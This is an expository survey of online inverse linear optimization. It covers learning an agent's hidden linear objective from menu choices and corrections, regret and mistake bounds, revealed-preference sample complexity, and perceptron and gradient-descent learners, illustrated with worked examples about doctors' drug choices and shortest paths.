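# Learning an agent's linear objective from its choices, and how many mistakes the learner makes

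## The problem and what is counted

Inverse optimization infers an objective from the decisions it explains. Given the actions someone has chosen, the task is to find weights under which those choices were the best available, whereas ordinary optimization starts with the objective and finds the best action. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, lists electricity markets and health care among the fields where analysts have estimated undisclosed objectives this way.

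The online version of the problem runs in rounds and counts the learner's mistakes. In each round, the learner, an algorithm, recommends one of several actions and then sees which one a second party, the agent, prefers. The learner tries to recommend actions that are about as good as the agent's own choices by the agent's standard. When that standard is a weighted sum of attributes, most papers call the problem online inverse linear optimization. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem under the name contextual recommendation. Its example is a map service that suggests a route and then observes which route the driver takes.

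### The protocol

*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) gives the example of a system that advises a junior doctor and later learns what a senior doctor would have done. In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the trainee is the learner. For each patient, the trainee proposes one of several possible treatments, and the senior doctor then names the one he or she prefers. The senior doctor has learned through long practice to weigh benefit against side effects and recovery time against cost, but this reasoning is mostly tacit, and the trainee never hears it.

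Suppose only two attributes count, effectiveness and mildness of side effects, and the senior doctor gives them weights 0.6 and 0.8. Drug A scores (0.9, 0.1) and drug B scores (0.3, 0.7). To the senior doctor, A is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.62 and B is worth 0.74. A trainee who believes the weights are 0.8 and 0.6 calculates 0.78 for A and 0.66 for B, so proposes A. The senior doctor answers "B". By the senior doctor's weights, A is worth 0.12 less than B, but the trainee does not learn that number.

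The agent has a fixed objective vector w* of d weights, which is hidden from the learner. Each round t = 1, 2, … has three steps.

1. A menu X_t appears. It is a set of available actions, each of them a vector of d attributes.
2. The learner recommends an action x̂_t from the menu.
3. The agent reveals x_t, an action from the same menu with the largest value ⟨w*, x⟩.

The inner product ⟨w*, x⟩ is the sum of x's attributes, each multiplied by its weight, as in the sums for the two drugs. The revealed action x_t is called the correction, even in rounds where it confirms the recommendation. Some papers call the agent the expert, the user or the human.

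The protocol does not restrict where the menus come from. The analysis lets an adversary choose each menu knowing everything that happened in earlier rounds, and when several actions tie for best, the adversary also chooses which one the agent reveals. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lets even the tie-breaking depend on the recommendation the learner has just made. The adversary cannot change w* or make the agent reveal an inferior action, so agents who sometimes choose inferior actions need a separate analysis. A guarantee against this adversary also holds for any less adversarial source of menus, so it needs no assumption that next month's patients will resemble last month's.

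### Regret, mistakes and ε-mistakes

The usual score is the regret, the total value that the recommendations lost over T rounds, measured by w*:

R_T = ⟨w*, x_1 − x̂_1⟩ + ⟨w*, x_2 − x̂_2⟩ + … + ⟨w*, x_T − x̂_T⟩.

No term is negative, because x_t is the best action on its menu. The round with the two drugs adds 0.12. The learner cannot compute the sum or any of its terms, because every term involves w*.

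The number of rounds T is the horizon, and much of the research concerns how regret depends on it. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but the total is about 1,000 after a million rounds and 10,000 after a hundred million. Growth like d log T is far slower, but the learner's total loss still increases without limit. A horizon-free bound does not contain T, so it limits the total loss even over an endless run. It still depends on the dimension d, the number of attributes that the agent weighs.

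The learner can achieve such bounds without seeing any numerical values because a correction identifies the best action on the whole menu. In the better-known linear bandit problem, the learner instead sees a noisy measurement of the value of the action it took, which turns out to be less useful. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that regret in stochastic linear bandits must grow at least like d√T in the worst case, while corrections allow d log T.

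One can count mistakes instead of adding up losses. A mistake is a round whose recommendation is not optimal under w*. Kitaoka counts every round in which the recommendation differs from the agent's action, which gives the same count when each menu has a single best action. An ε-mistake is a round whose loss exceeds a tolerance ε fixed in advance.

This second count goes back to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), who wanted an AI system that acts for a person to surprise that person as rarely as possible. Their paper calls the learner the "agent" and the agent the "human". In their setting, the human corrects the learner only when the loss exceeds ε, so the learner always knows whether it has just made an ε-mistake. In the protocol above, the learner receives a correction every round but isn't told whether it made an ε-mistake. For example, a trainee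 whose proposal differs from the senior doctor's cannot tell whether the proposal was bad or the two treatments were equally good.

### Two kinds of learner, and a common scale

In round t, a proper learner chooses a non-zero vector ŵ_t as its guess at w* before it sees the menu. It then recommends the action on the menu that scores highest under ŵ_t. Each recommendation therefore takes only one ordinary optimization over the menu, such as a shortest-path computation for a map service with an enormous number of possible routes. The learner also always has an explicit estimate of the agent's objective.

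Any other learner is improper. It may choose its recommendation by any rule that uses the menu and the past, without basing it on a single objective. Take a menu of five actions: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). Under any non-zero estimate, at least one of the first four has positive value, so a proper learner never recommends (0, 0). An improper learner can recommend it as a hedge. If w* has length at most one, (0, 0) loses at most 1, while a wrong guess among the other four can lose 2. The learner in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) is improper. It takes a weighted vote among many tests, each of which accepts or rejects an action, and recommends the action with the most votes.

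Doubling every weight in w* doubles every loss without changing the agent's choices, so two regret bounds are comparable only on the same scale. The newest papers, by Cai and colleagues and by Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*), use unit-ball scaling, in which w* and all actions have Euclidean length at most one, so the loss in a round is at most 2. Besbes and colleagues instead give w* length one and require any two actions on a menu to be at most one apart, which limits the loss in a round to 1. Sakaue and colleagues use general constants for the sizes of the menus and of the set of candidate objectives.

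Ignoring the scale of the objective vectors can distort how the bound depends on d. Dewasurendra proves that on some instances every learner has an expected loss of at least d/2. The objective vectors in those instances have entries of +1 and −1, so their length is √d. Cai and colleagues note that shrinking them to unit length turns the bound into √d/2, which lowers it from 50 to 5 when there are a hundred attributes.

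### What choices cannot reveal

Multiplying w* by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of options on any menu, so choices depend only on the direction of w*, and the learner cannot infer its length from them. An analysis can therefore assume any convenient bound on the length, as Oki and Sakaue (2026) do in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*.

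The agent's choices can also fail to reveal parts of the direction. If all the drugs on each menu cost the same, the weight on cost never affects a choice, so it could be zero or enormous. In general, w* and w* + v lead to the same choices whenever v gives all the actions on each menu the same value. Amin and colleagues call two objectives behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal behaviour in every possible task. In their setting, where rewards attach to states of the world, adding the same constant to every state's reward produces an equivalent objective.

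Even when a weight affects decisions, a choice from a short menu narrows it only to a range. In the example, preferring B to A is consistent with every pair of weights that puts at least as much on mildness as on effectiveness. Gollapudi and colleagues call the set of objectives that agree with all choices so far the knowledge set. Each correction shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged, and the set always remains convex. An adversary can keep it from shrinking further by presenting the same menu every round. After the first round, the learner copies the correction and loses nothing more, although it has learned almost nothing about w*.

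Curved menus are an exception. If the menu is the full unit ball, the agent's best action is the unit vector in the direction of w*, so a single correction reveals that direction. Oki and Sakaue make the same observation about ellipsoids and conclude that the difficult menus are those with corners and flat sides, which are typical of combinatorial problems.

Low regret is therefore a weaker goal than identifying w*, and a learner can achieve it even where identification is impossible. The learner's estimate can stay badly wrong without adding regret, as long as the error never leads it to recommend a worse option from a menu. When the error does lead to a worse recommendation, the correction gives the learner information about w*.

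### The half-space inequality

For proper learners, a short calculation ties the loss in a round to the information in the correction. Fix one round and drop the index t. The learner holds ŵ and recommends x̂, the agent reveals x, and δ = x − x̂ is the difference between the two actions. Because x is best under w*, ⟨w*, δ⟩ ≥ 0. Because x̂ is best under ŵ, ⟨ŵ, δ⟩ ≤ 0. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives

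⟨w* − ŵ, δ⟩ = ⟨w*, δ⟩ − ⟨ŵ, δ⟩ ≥ ⟨w*, δ⟩ ≥ 0.

The term ⟨w*, δ⟩ is the loss in value from the recommendation. In the example, δ = (−0.6, 0.6) and w* − ŵ = (−0.2, 0.2), so the left-hand side is 0.24 and the loss is 0.12.

The vectors w with ⟨w − ŵ, δ⟩ ≥ 0 form a half-space that contains w* and whose boundary passes through the current estimate ŵ. Under unit-ball scaling, δ has length at most 2, so the distance from w* to the boundary is at least half the loss. A recommendation with a large loss therefore means that w* is well inside the half-space. The learner can use ŵ and δ to determine which side of the boundary w* is on, but not how far away it is.

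The learner could conclude slightly more, because the choice of x over x̂ implies ⟨w, δ⟩ ≥ 0 for every candidate objective w. This half-space has its boundary through the origin and lies inside the one whose boundary passes through ŵ. In the two-drug example, it requires the weight on mildness to be at least the weight on effectiveness, while the looser half-space allows it to be up to 0.2 smaller. The looser half-space is useful because it is linked to regret: it compares w* with the learner's estimate, and its slack is never smaller than the loss.

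The left-hand side of the inequality, summed over all rounds, is what Cai and colleagues call the symmetrized regret. It equals R_T plus a second non-negative sum, which adds up how much higher the recommendations score than the agent's actions under the learner's estimates. Sakaue and colleagues interpret this second sum as a measure of how poorly the estimates explain the agent's actions. For the two drugs, it contributes 0.78 − 0.66 = 0.12. An upper bound on the symmetrized regret is also an upper bound on R_T, and several proofs in this literature bound the symmetrized regret because it is easier to handle.

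The argument predates the recent papers. Amin and colleagues subtracted the same two inequalities in 2017 to show that each ε-mistake places w* more than ε inside the half-space, in units where δ is not normalized. Gollapudi and colleagues used the same argument in 2021 to turn the problem into a geometric search for a hidden point. The argument requires a proper learner, since an improper learner has no ŵ to put into the second inequality.

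### Endless mistakes with finite regret

A two-dimensional example shows how the two ways of scoring the learner differ. Let w* be a unit vector at an unknown angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. In each round, the adversary takes the midpoint m of the interval of angles that are still possible and offers a menu of two actions, the unit vectors u and −u, where u points at angle m + 90 degrees. The value of u under w* is sin(θ − m), so u is the better action if θ is above m, and −u is better if θ is below m.

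The learner recommends one of them, and the adversary has the agent reveal the other, then continues with the half of the interval that fits this answer. The agent's answers stay consistent because the remaining interval always contains angles that make all of them correct. After any number of rounds T, the adversary can pick w* from the interior of the remaining interval, which makes all T recommendations mistakes. For an endless run, the adversary also trims a sliver from both ends of each half, which keeps θ away from every earlier midpoint and so rules out ties. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can simulate the exchange in advance and fix w* before the first round.

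The losses, however, shrink as fast as the interval does. Choosing the wrong one of u and −u gives a loss of 2|sin(θ − m)|, and θ is at most half the interval's length from m. That length starts at π/2 radians and is at most π/2ᵗ in round t. Since 2 sin(a/2) < a for 0 < a ≤ π/2, the loss in round t is below π/2ᵗ. These bounds add up to π over infinitely many rounds.

| Round | Remaining interval | Largest possible loss | Largest possible total |
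|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 45° | 0.77 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 11.25° | 0.20 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5.6° | 0.10 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 0.18° | 0.003 | 2.96 |

The loss in the table agrees with a general result of Besbes and colleagues. If all the objectives that are still possible lie in a cone with a half-angle α of at most 90 degrees, a learner that bases its recommendations on the cone's axis loses at most sin α. In the table, α is half the remaining interval, and the loss has an extra factor of 2 because the two actions are two units apart, while the scaling used by Besbes and colleagues allows at most one.

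If the adversary draws θ uniformly from the quarter circle before the first round and halves the interval according to the true answers, each correction is a fair coin toss, independent of everything the learner has seen. Any learner, even one that randomizes, is then wrong in half of the rounds on average. Amin and colleagues used the same halving on each coordinate of w* in turn to prove a lower bound on the number of ε-mistakes.

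So a bound on regret, even a horizon-free one, does not bound the number of mistakes. Cai and colleagues' statement that under a horizon-free bound "mistakes are not merely rare but exhausted" is too strong if taken literally, because the learner in the example never stops making mistakes, even though its total regret stays bounded. Sakaue is more careful, and notes that the horizon-free regret bound in that paper comes with no claim that the number of suboptimal recommendations is finite. The example needs menus whose two actions become ever closer in value, and Kitaoka obtains a finite number of mistakes by assuming a margin condition that excludes such menus.

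Each ε-mistake adds more than ε to the total regret, and no round reduces it. A learner whose total regret is at most R therefore makes at most R/ε such mistakes, however long the run. Gupta and colleagues' learner keeps regret below 13√d for every horizon. With d = 100 attributes, its total regret stays below 130, so at most 1,300 of its recommendations lose more than 0.1 each.

The number of rounds with loss above ε can be far smaller than R/ε. In the bisection example, the loss exceeds ε only while 2ᵗ is below π/ε, so this happens in at most log₂(π/ε) rounds. For ε = 0.01 that is 8 rounds, while the bound R/ε allows almost 300. Dewasurendra proves a sharper bound of this kind for linear objectives in general. It grows like d log(1/ε) and holds for the same learner at all the tolerances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

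Such a bound can also limit the regret. Regret equals the area under the curve of the number of ε-mistakes plotted against ε, because a round that loses 0.12 adds one to the count for every ε from 0 up to 0.12. The count may grow without limit as ε approaches zero, as it does in the bisection example, but the area stays finite as long as the count grows no faster than log(1/ε). If the count grew like 1/ε, the area would be infinite.

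## Inferring a linear objective from recorded choices, 1992 to 2026

In the older, offline version of the problem, the learner receives a record of menus and the agent's choice from each, and looks for an objective that fits these choices, without any corrections. At first, researchers sought only an objective that explains the recorded choices. From 2006 onwards, they also asked how well such an objective predicts later choices.

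### From earthquakes to linear programs

Optimization researchers took up inverse problems because of a question in seismology. Geologists divide a zone into square cells and want to know how long seismic waves take to cross each one. They cannot measure these crossing times accurately, but they can record when the waves from an earthquake reach each observation station. If the waves travel along the quickest paths, the crossing times must give shortest-path times that match the recorded arrivals. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, solved one version with convex quadratic programming, minimizing the sum of squared changes to rough estimates of the crossing times.

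Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, studied linear programs in general, which are problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. Given a cost vector and an observed solution, they looked for the smallest change to the costs that makes the solution optimal. In the simplest case, the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the individual costs.

Suppose a map service estimates the driving times on five one-way roads, as shown in the second column of the table. The quickest route from Home to Work by these estimates is Home–A–B–Work, at 6 minutes. But a driver who always takes the quickest route drives Home–A–Work, which has an estimated time of 9 minutes.

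| Road | Estimated minutes | Difference between labels | Corrected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to Work | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Home to B | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A to Work | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Labels on the junctions, read as arrival times, can certify that a route is quickest. No other route can be faster if every road takes at least the difference between the labels at its two ends, and every road on the route takes exactly that difference. In the inverse problem the labels and the corrected times are both unknown, and these conditions are linear in them. The total change is also linear once each change is written as a nonnegative increase minus a nonnegative decrease. The inverse problem is therefore a linear program too, and Ahuja and Orlin prove that the inverse of every linear program is a linear program.

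Shortest paths are easier still, because an ordinary shortest-path computation gives the labels. In this example, the labels are 0 for Home, 2 for A, 3 for B and 6 for Work. Only the road from A to Work breaks the conditions. It takes 7 minutes but its labels differ by 4, so the service cuts its estimate by 3. A smaller change would not be enough, because the observed route was 3 minutes too slow and changing one road's estimate by a minute closes the gap by at most a minute.

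The answer is not unique, because adding 3 minutes to the road from B to Work instead also makes the driver's route optimal with the same total change. We can't tell from a single observed trip which estimate was wrong. Both corrections leave the driver's route tied with another one, because the smallest change is only just enough to make the observed route one of the best.

Ahuja and Orlin apply the same mathematics to road tolls, where a planner changes the costs so that drivers choose the routes that are best for traffic as a whole. They also show that, under mild conditions, if a problem with linear costs can be solved in polynomial time, its inverse can be too.

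### Objectives that explain everything

Without estimates to stay close to, like those the map service had, the recorded choices only constrain w to satisfy ⟨w, x_t − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every action x on every menu X_t. The vector w = 0 satisfies all these inequalities whatever the agent did, because an agent with that objective is indifferent between all actions.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies how to recover a reward function from the optimal behaviour of an agent that acts in a sequence of states. The objective is linear in the rewards, because the value of a way of behaving is the sum of the states' rewards, each weighted by how often the agent can expect to visit that state, with later visits discounted. Ng and Russell characterized all the reward functions that make the observed behaviour optimal and found very many. They proposed using a linear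 program to choose the one that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

A normalization such as requiring the weights to add up to one excludes the zero vector. It works only if the true weights have a positive sum, but it keeps the set of candidates convex, which requiring the weight vector to have length one would not. It still allows objectives that are almost as uninformative as the zero vector. If all the drugs on every menu cost the same, an objective that puts all its weight on cost satisfies the normalization and is consistent with every choice the senior doctor made, but it does not help in choosing the next drug.

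Requiring a margin also rules out these objectives. The learner can require the chosen action to beat every alternative by a fixed amount, say ⟨w, x_t − x⟩ ≥ 1, and take the shortest vector w that satisfies this. Neither the zero vector nor the cost-only objective qualifies, since both produce ties. In the example with two drugs, where the senior doctor chose B = (0.3, 0.7) over A = (0.9, 0.1), the shortest qualifying vector is about (−0.83, 0.83). It ranks B strictly above A, but its weight on effectiveness is negative, while the senior doctor's real weights are 0.6 and 0.8. One choice is far too little data, and the early papers did not specify how much would be enough.

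### How many purchases a forecast needs

Economists had long studied a similar question, called revealed preference. A buyer faces prices and a budget and buys the affordable bundle of goods that he or she values most. Here the buyer is the agent and the affordable bundles are the menu. In the 1960s, Afriat characterized the purchase records that some increasing utility function can explain. Whenever such a function exists, a concave, piecewise linear one can also explain the record.

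That flexibility makes forecasting difficult. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) credit Beigman and Vohra (2006) with first asking for predictions of future purchases, assuming that prices and budgets are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Beigman and Vohra proved that if the utility may be any increasing function, no finite number of purchases allows a non-trivial guarantee for every distribution. They obtained a positive result by limiting how abruptly the buyer's purchases may change.

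Zadimoghaddam and Roth restricted the class of utility functions instead, in the simplest case to linear functions. A buyer with a linear utility ranks the goods by value per unit of money and buys down the list until the budget runs out. Suppose bread costs 2 and cheese costs 3, and the buyer takes more bread than cheese. Then a unit of bread is worth at least 2/3 as much as a unit of cheese. If bread costs 3 and cheese costs 2 on another day, and the buyer takes more cheese, bread is worth at most 3/2 as much. The learner can now predict which good the buyer will buy first, except when the ratio of their prices is between 2/3 and 3/2.

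The algorithm keeps such an interval for every pair of goods. Let q be both the acceptable rate of wrong forecasts and the acceptable probability that the whole procedure fails. With d goods there are on the order of d² pairs, so Zadimoghaddam and Roth allow each pair an error of about q/d², which keeps the total within q. The algorithm then needs on the order of d² log(d²/q)/q recorded purchases.

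In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) reduced the number of purchases needed by a factor of about d. They compute the shortest weight vector with a margin of 1, as in the previous example, using a standard method called a support vector machine. They assume that ties between bundles have probability zero. With failure probability β, their method needs at most on the order of (d log(1/q) + log(1/β))/q purchases, and any method needs at least on the order of (d − 1 + log(1/β))/q. For d = 100 goods and an error rate q of 1 per cent, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of purchases needed falls from a million to ten thousand.

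The reduction comes from treating the weights as one vector, which about d of the purchases determine. The other purchases serve as tests. If the vector gave wrong forecasts at a rate above q, it would pass m − d independent tests with probability at most (1 − q)^(m − d). The learner does not know in advance which d purchases will determine the vector, so the proof must cover every possible selection, which adds the factor log(1/q).

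These sample sizes apply to a learner that only watches. Balcan and colleagues show that a learner can recover the weights exactly if it can set the prices and budgets itself.

### A convex measure of misfit

All these methods look for an objective that fits every recorded choice, and a single slip by the agent can leave none. The learner then needs a measure of how badly a candidate fits. The obvious one is the squared distance between the action the candidate predicts and the action the agent took. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, call it the predictability loss and note that minimizing it is NP-hard even for linear objectives. They propose the suboptimality loss instead, which for a candidate w and a recorded choice x_t from the menu X_t is

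ℓ_t(w) = max over x in X_t of ⟨w, x⟩ − ⟨w, x_t⟩.

This is the value the agent would have given up by choosing x_t if w were the true objective. It is zero exactly when w explains the choice. With the trainee's weights (0.8 and 0.6) and the senior doctor's choice of B, it is 0.78 − 0.66 = 0.12. Symmetrized regret adds this same quantity to ordinary regret.

For each fixed action x, the difference ⟨w, x − x_t⟩ is linear in w, so the loss is convex because it is the maximum of these linear functions. In the example, the loss is the larger of 0 and 0.6(w₁ − w₂), where w₁ is the weight on effectiveness. It falls steadily as the two weights approach each other and stays at zero once w₂ is larger. The predictability loss for the same choice is 0.72 whenever w₁ exceeds w₂ and drops to zero when they are equal, so its gradient is zero while w₁ is larger and a solver can't use it to choose a direction.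 Convexity also lets a learner improve its estimate by gradient steps after each correction, which became the basis of the first online methods.

The convex loss is zero at w = 0, so it still needs a normalization. A small loss also doesn't guarantee a good prediction when the objective is linear. In the example, weights of 0.701 and 0.700 have a loss of only 0.0006, yet they lead to a prediction of drug A. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues bound the distance between prediction and choice by the suboptimality loss, but only for objectives with enough curvature, and linear objectives have none.

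To avoid fitting the agent's errors, the learner can minimize the worst-case loss over all distributions of menus and choices within a fixed distance of the recorded data. For linear objectives, this robust problem is still convex.

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, kept the sum of squared distances because it gives consistent estimates. They prove two kinds of consistency for noisy observations of optimal choices. Risk consistency means that, as the data grow, the estimate comes to predict as well as the best candidate. Estimation consistency means that the estimate approaches the true parameters, which is possible only if choices can reveal them. Both results describe the limit of unlimited data and do not give the error after a finite number of choices.

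### Error of order d/T

For agents who never slip, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, settled how fast the error falls. They assume that the menus come independently from one distribution and that each menu has a single best action. Their main estimator requires

⟨w, x_t − x⟩ ≥ ‖x_t − x‖ for every action x on every recorded menu,

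and picks, for instance, the shortest such w. The margin here grows with the distance between the two actions, whereas a fixed margin of 1 would be impossible to meet on a menu with alternatives arbitrarily close to the chosen one. Some w must satisfy all the requirements, which is automatic when the menus are finite.

After T recorded choices, with probability at least 1 − β, this estimator picks the wrong action on at most a fraction 2(d + log(1/β))/T of new menus. With a hundred attributes, ten thousand choices and β = 0.01, the bound is 2.1 per cent. It has no log(1/q) factor and holds for both finite and infinite menus.

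Fatemi and colleagues use a theorem by Campi and Garatti about optimization under randomly drawn constraints to show that the error, averaged over the data, is at most d/(T + 1). To see why, suppose we set aside one of T + 1 choices at random and fit w to the other T. If w gets the missing choice wrong, putting that choice back must change the solution. A convex program with d unknowns has at most d constraints whose removal changes its solution, so at most d of the T + 1 choices can cause an error when set aside. The chance of picking one of them is at most d/(T + 1).

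The same bound holds in the online protocol if the menus are still random. A learner that refits w after every correction makes a mistake in round t with probability at most d/t once t exceeds d. Summing over T rounds gives at most d + d log(T/d) expected mistakes, or about 1,020 in a million rounds with a hundred attributes. Under unit-ball scaling, each mistake adds at most 2 to the regret, so the expected regret is at most twice this bound, which is of order d log T. The bound on mistakes does not hold without random menus, because the adversary in the bisection example forces a mistake in every round.

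Simulations by Fatemi and colleagues agree with the rate. With 15 actions per menu and 5, 10 or 20 attributes, the error fell roughly as 1/T over 300 recorded choices, and the estimator with the margin did best in each case.

Fatemi and colleagues prove two lower bounds. For the error rate, they show that no learner can improve on the order d/T for every distribution of menus. For regret, they construct a distribution on which the expected total is at least d log((T + 1)/(d + 1)), but this bound applies only to learners that pick the consistent objective furthest in some fixed direction, which is a corner of the set of consistent objectives. They conclude that random menus are effectively as hard as adversarial ones for these learners. Other learners can do much better. The 13√d bound of Gupta and colleagues also covers random menus, so d log T is no longer the best known rate for regret.

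### When an adversary picks the menus

The argument with the missing choice depends on the next menu being like the recorded ones. If an adversary designs each menu around the learner's current estimate, the learner can do well on past menus and still err on the next. In the bisection example, regret stayed small because the losses shrank quickly. With three or more attributes, the losses may not shrink, even if the learner always refits its estimate to all past corrections.

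Besbes and colleagues studied a natural rule that takes the centre of the narrowest cone containing all the objectives still possible. They proved that on some sequences of menus its regret grows in proportion to T, the worst possible order. With three attributes, the possible directions of w* form a patch on a sphere, and the estimate is the centre of the smallest circle around it. Suppose the patch is small and round, and a correction removes half of it. The smallest circle around the remaining half is the same as before, so the estimate does not move and now lies on that half's straight edge.

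The adversary then offers two actions that are equally good under every objective on a line just inside that edge. The estimate is on the wrong side of the line, so the learner recommends the worse action. The correction cuts off only a sliver, and the estimate moves by no more than the sliver's width. If w* is well inside the half-patch, the next loss is almost as large as the last, and the adversary can repeat this for all T rounds by making the slivers thin enough. This fails with only two attributes, because the patch is an interval and any correction that rules out its midpoint removes at least half of it.

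## Learning from corrections with gradient steps, 2012 to 2020

If a learner moves its estimate a short way after each correction, its regret grows at most like √T, even when an adversary chooses the menus. The learner does not have to fit all past corrections. The first result of this kind came from research on search engines, where the corrections are weaker than in the protocol described so far.

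### Improvements instead of best choices

People who search the web can rarely name the best possible ranking of the results, but a learner can infer a better ranking than the one shown from their clicks. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) describe a search engine that lists pages A, B, C and D for a user who clicks on B and D. The user would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, although some other ranking may be better still. They call learning from such improvements coactive learning.

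Here the menu contains all possible rankings, each with a vector of attributes, and the user is the agent. The learner recommends x̂_t, and the agent returns an action x̄_t that need not be the best action x_t. Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the quality of this feedback by

⟨w*, x̄_t − x̂_t⟩ ≥ α⟨w*, x_t − x̂_t⟩ − ξ_t.

The parameter α, above 0 and at most 1, is the minimum share of the possible improvement that the agent must deliver. If a recommendation is 0.12 worse than the best action and α is 0.5, the returned action must be at least 0.06 better than the recommendation. The slack ξ_t ≥ 0 allows for rounds in which the agent improves by less than this or returns an action worse than the recommendation. With α = 1 and no slack, the agent always returns a best action, as in the usual protocol.

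Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts from ŵ_1 = 0, recommends the action that scores highest under its estimate, and adds the difference between the two actions:

ŵ_{t+1} = ŵ_t + x̄_t − x̂_t.

It does not need to know α or the slacks. Under unit-ball scaling, its regret satisfies

R_T ≤ (2√T + ξ_1 + … + ξ_T)/α.

The proof compares the estimate's length with its inner product with w*. Since x̂_t is the best action under ŵ_t, the vector x̄_t − x̂_t has a nonpositive inner product with ŵ_t, so each update adds at most ‖x̄_t − x̂_t‖² ≤ 4 to the estimate's squared length. After T rounds the length is at most 2√T. Each update also increases ⟨w*, ŵ_t⟩ by the improvement ⟨w*, x̄_t − x̂_t⟩. Because w* has length at most one, this inner product cannot exceed the length of the estimate, so the improvements sum to at most 2√T. Combining this with the quality condition gives a bound on regret.

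Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether clicks give improved rankings, using records of 16 students who had answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the original list, then scored both lists using the relevance judgements of five assessors. The new list was better for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. The clicks remained informative when the students saw Google's top ten results in reverse order.

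They also ran the perceptron on a Yahoo dataset of search results with relevance ratings. When the simulated feedback came from ratings that no linear objective fits perfectly, the average regret settled above zero, as the slack term in the bound suggests. For most of the run, it was still lower than the average regret of a support vector machine that they retrained periodically. The perceptron took about 30 minutes to run, compared with 20 hours for the support vector machine.

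Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that regret of order √T is the best possible in general, but their example needs as many attributes as rounds. In round t, the menu contains two actions that differ only in attribute t, with values +1 and −1, and the agent prefers whichever one the learner did not recommend. Each weight in w* is +1/√T or −1/√T, so the learner loses 2/√T in every round and 2√T in total. With a fixed number of attributes d, the example lasts only d rounds and gives a total loss of 2√d, so it doesn't show whether regret must keep growing with T.

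### The correction as a gradient

*Emulating the Expert* (Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider, 2017) reduced the problem to online linear optimization and so obtained the √T rate for agents who reveal their best action. In online linear optimization, a learner picks a vector each round and then incurs a loss that is linear in the vector. Standard algorithms guarantee that the total loss is not much higher than that of any single vector chosen in hindsight.

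For the reduction, let g_t = x̂_t − x_t and let the loss of a candidate w be ⟨w, g_t⟩, with the recommendation x̂_t held fixed. The loss of the learner's estimate minus the loss of w* is

⟨ŵ_t − w*, g_t⟩,

the same quantity as on the left of the half-space inequality. Its sum over all rounds is the symmetrized regret. A guarantee that the learner does not do much worse than w* in hindsight is therefore already a bound on regret.

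The learner can hold x̂_t fixed even though a different estimate would have led to a different recommendation. For any w, the suboptimality loss is at least ⟨w, x̂_t − x_t⟩, because x̂_t is one of the actions over which the loss takes the maximum, and the two are equal at w = ŵ_t. So g_t is a subgradient, which is used in place of a gradient where a convex function has a kink. The algorithms also allow an adversary to choose each loss after seeing the learner's vector, so g_t can depend on the estimate.

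The learner only has to find the best action on a menu for a given objective, so it can handle menus of yes-or-no decisions. The earlier methods based on linear programming duality do not work in general for such menus.

The 2017 paper uses multiplicative weights, which requires the weights in w* to be non-negative and add up to one. The learner starts with equal weights and updates each weight i by

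ŵ_{t+1,i} ∝ ŵ_{t,i} (1 − η g_{t,i}/K),

where K is the largest difference in any single attribute between two actions on a menu, and η is the step size. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one again. An attribute loses weight if the recommended action had more of it than the agent's choice, and gains weight if it had less. With η = √(ln d/T), the regret is at most 2K√(T ln d). Going from 100 attributes to 10,000 doubles ln d and so raises this bound by only about 41 per cent.

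Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, a longer version that they last revised in 2020, added online gradient descent, which also allows negative weights:

ŵ_{t+1} = Π(ŵ_t − η g_t).

Here Π maps a vector to the nearest point in the set of candidate objectives. Under unit-ball scaling, this set is the unit ball, so Π shrinks any vector longer than one to length one.

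The proof tracks the distance to w*. Since w* is in the ball, Π cannot move the estimate further from it, so

‖ŵ_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖ŵ_t − w*‖² − 2η⟨ŵ_t − w*, g_t⟩ + η²‖g_t‖².

If the learner starts at zero, the initial squared distance is at most 1. The squared length of g_t is at most 4. Adding up the inequalities for all T rounds and dividing by 2η gives

R_T ≤ symmetrized regret ≤ 1/(2η) + 2ηT.

The first term is large when the steps are small and take too long to reach w*, and the second is large when the steps are large and overshoot it. The terms balance at η = 1/(2√T), where the bound is 2√T. Bärmann and colleagues also let the step size shrink like 1/√t, so the learner doesn't need to know T in advance. Their general bound is 6√T on this scale.

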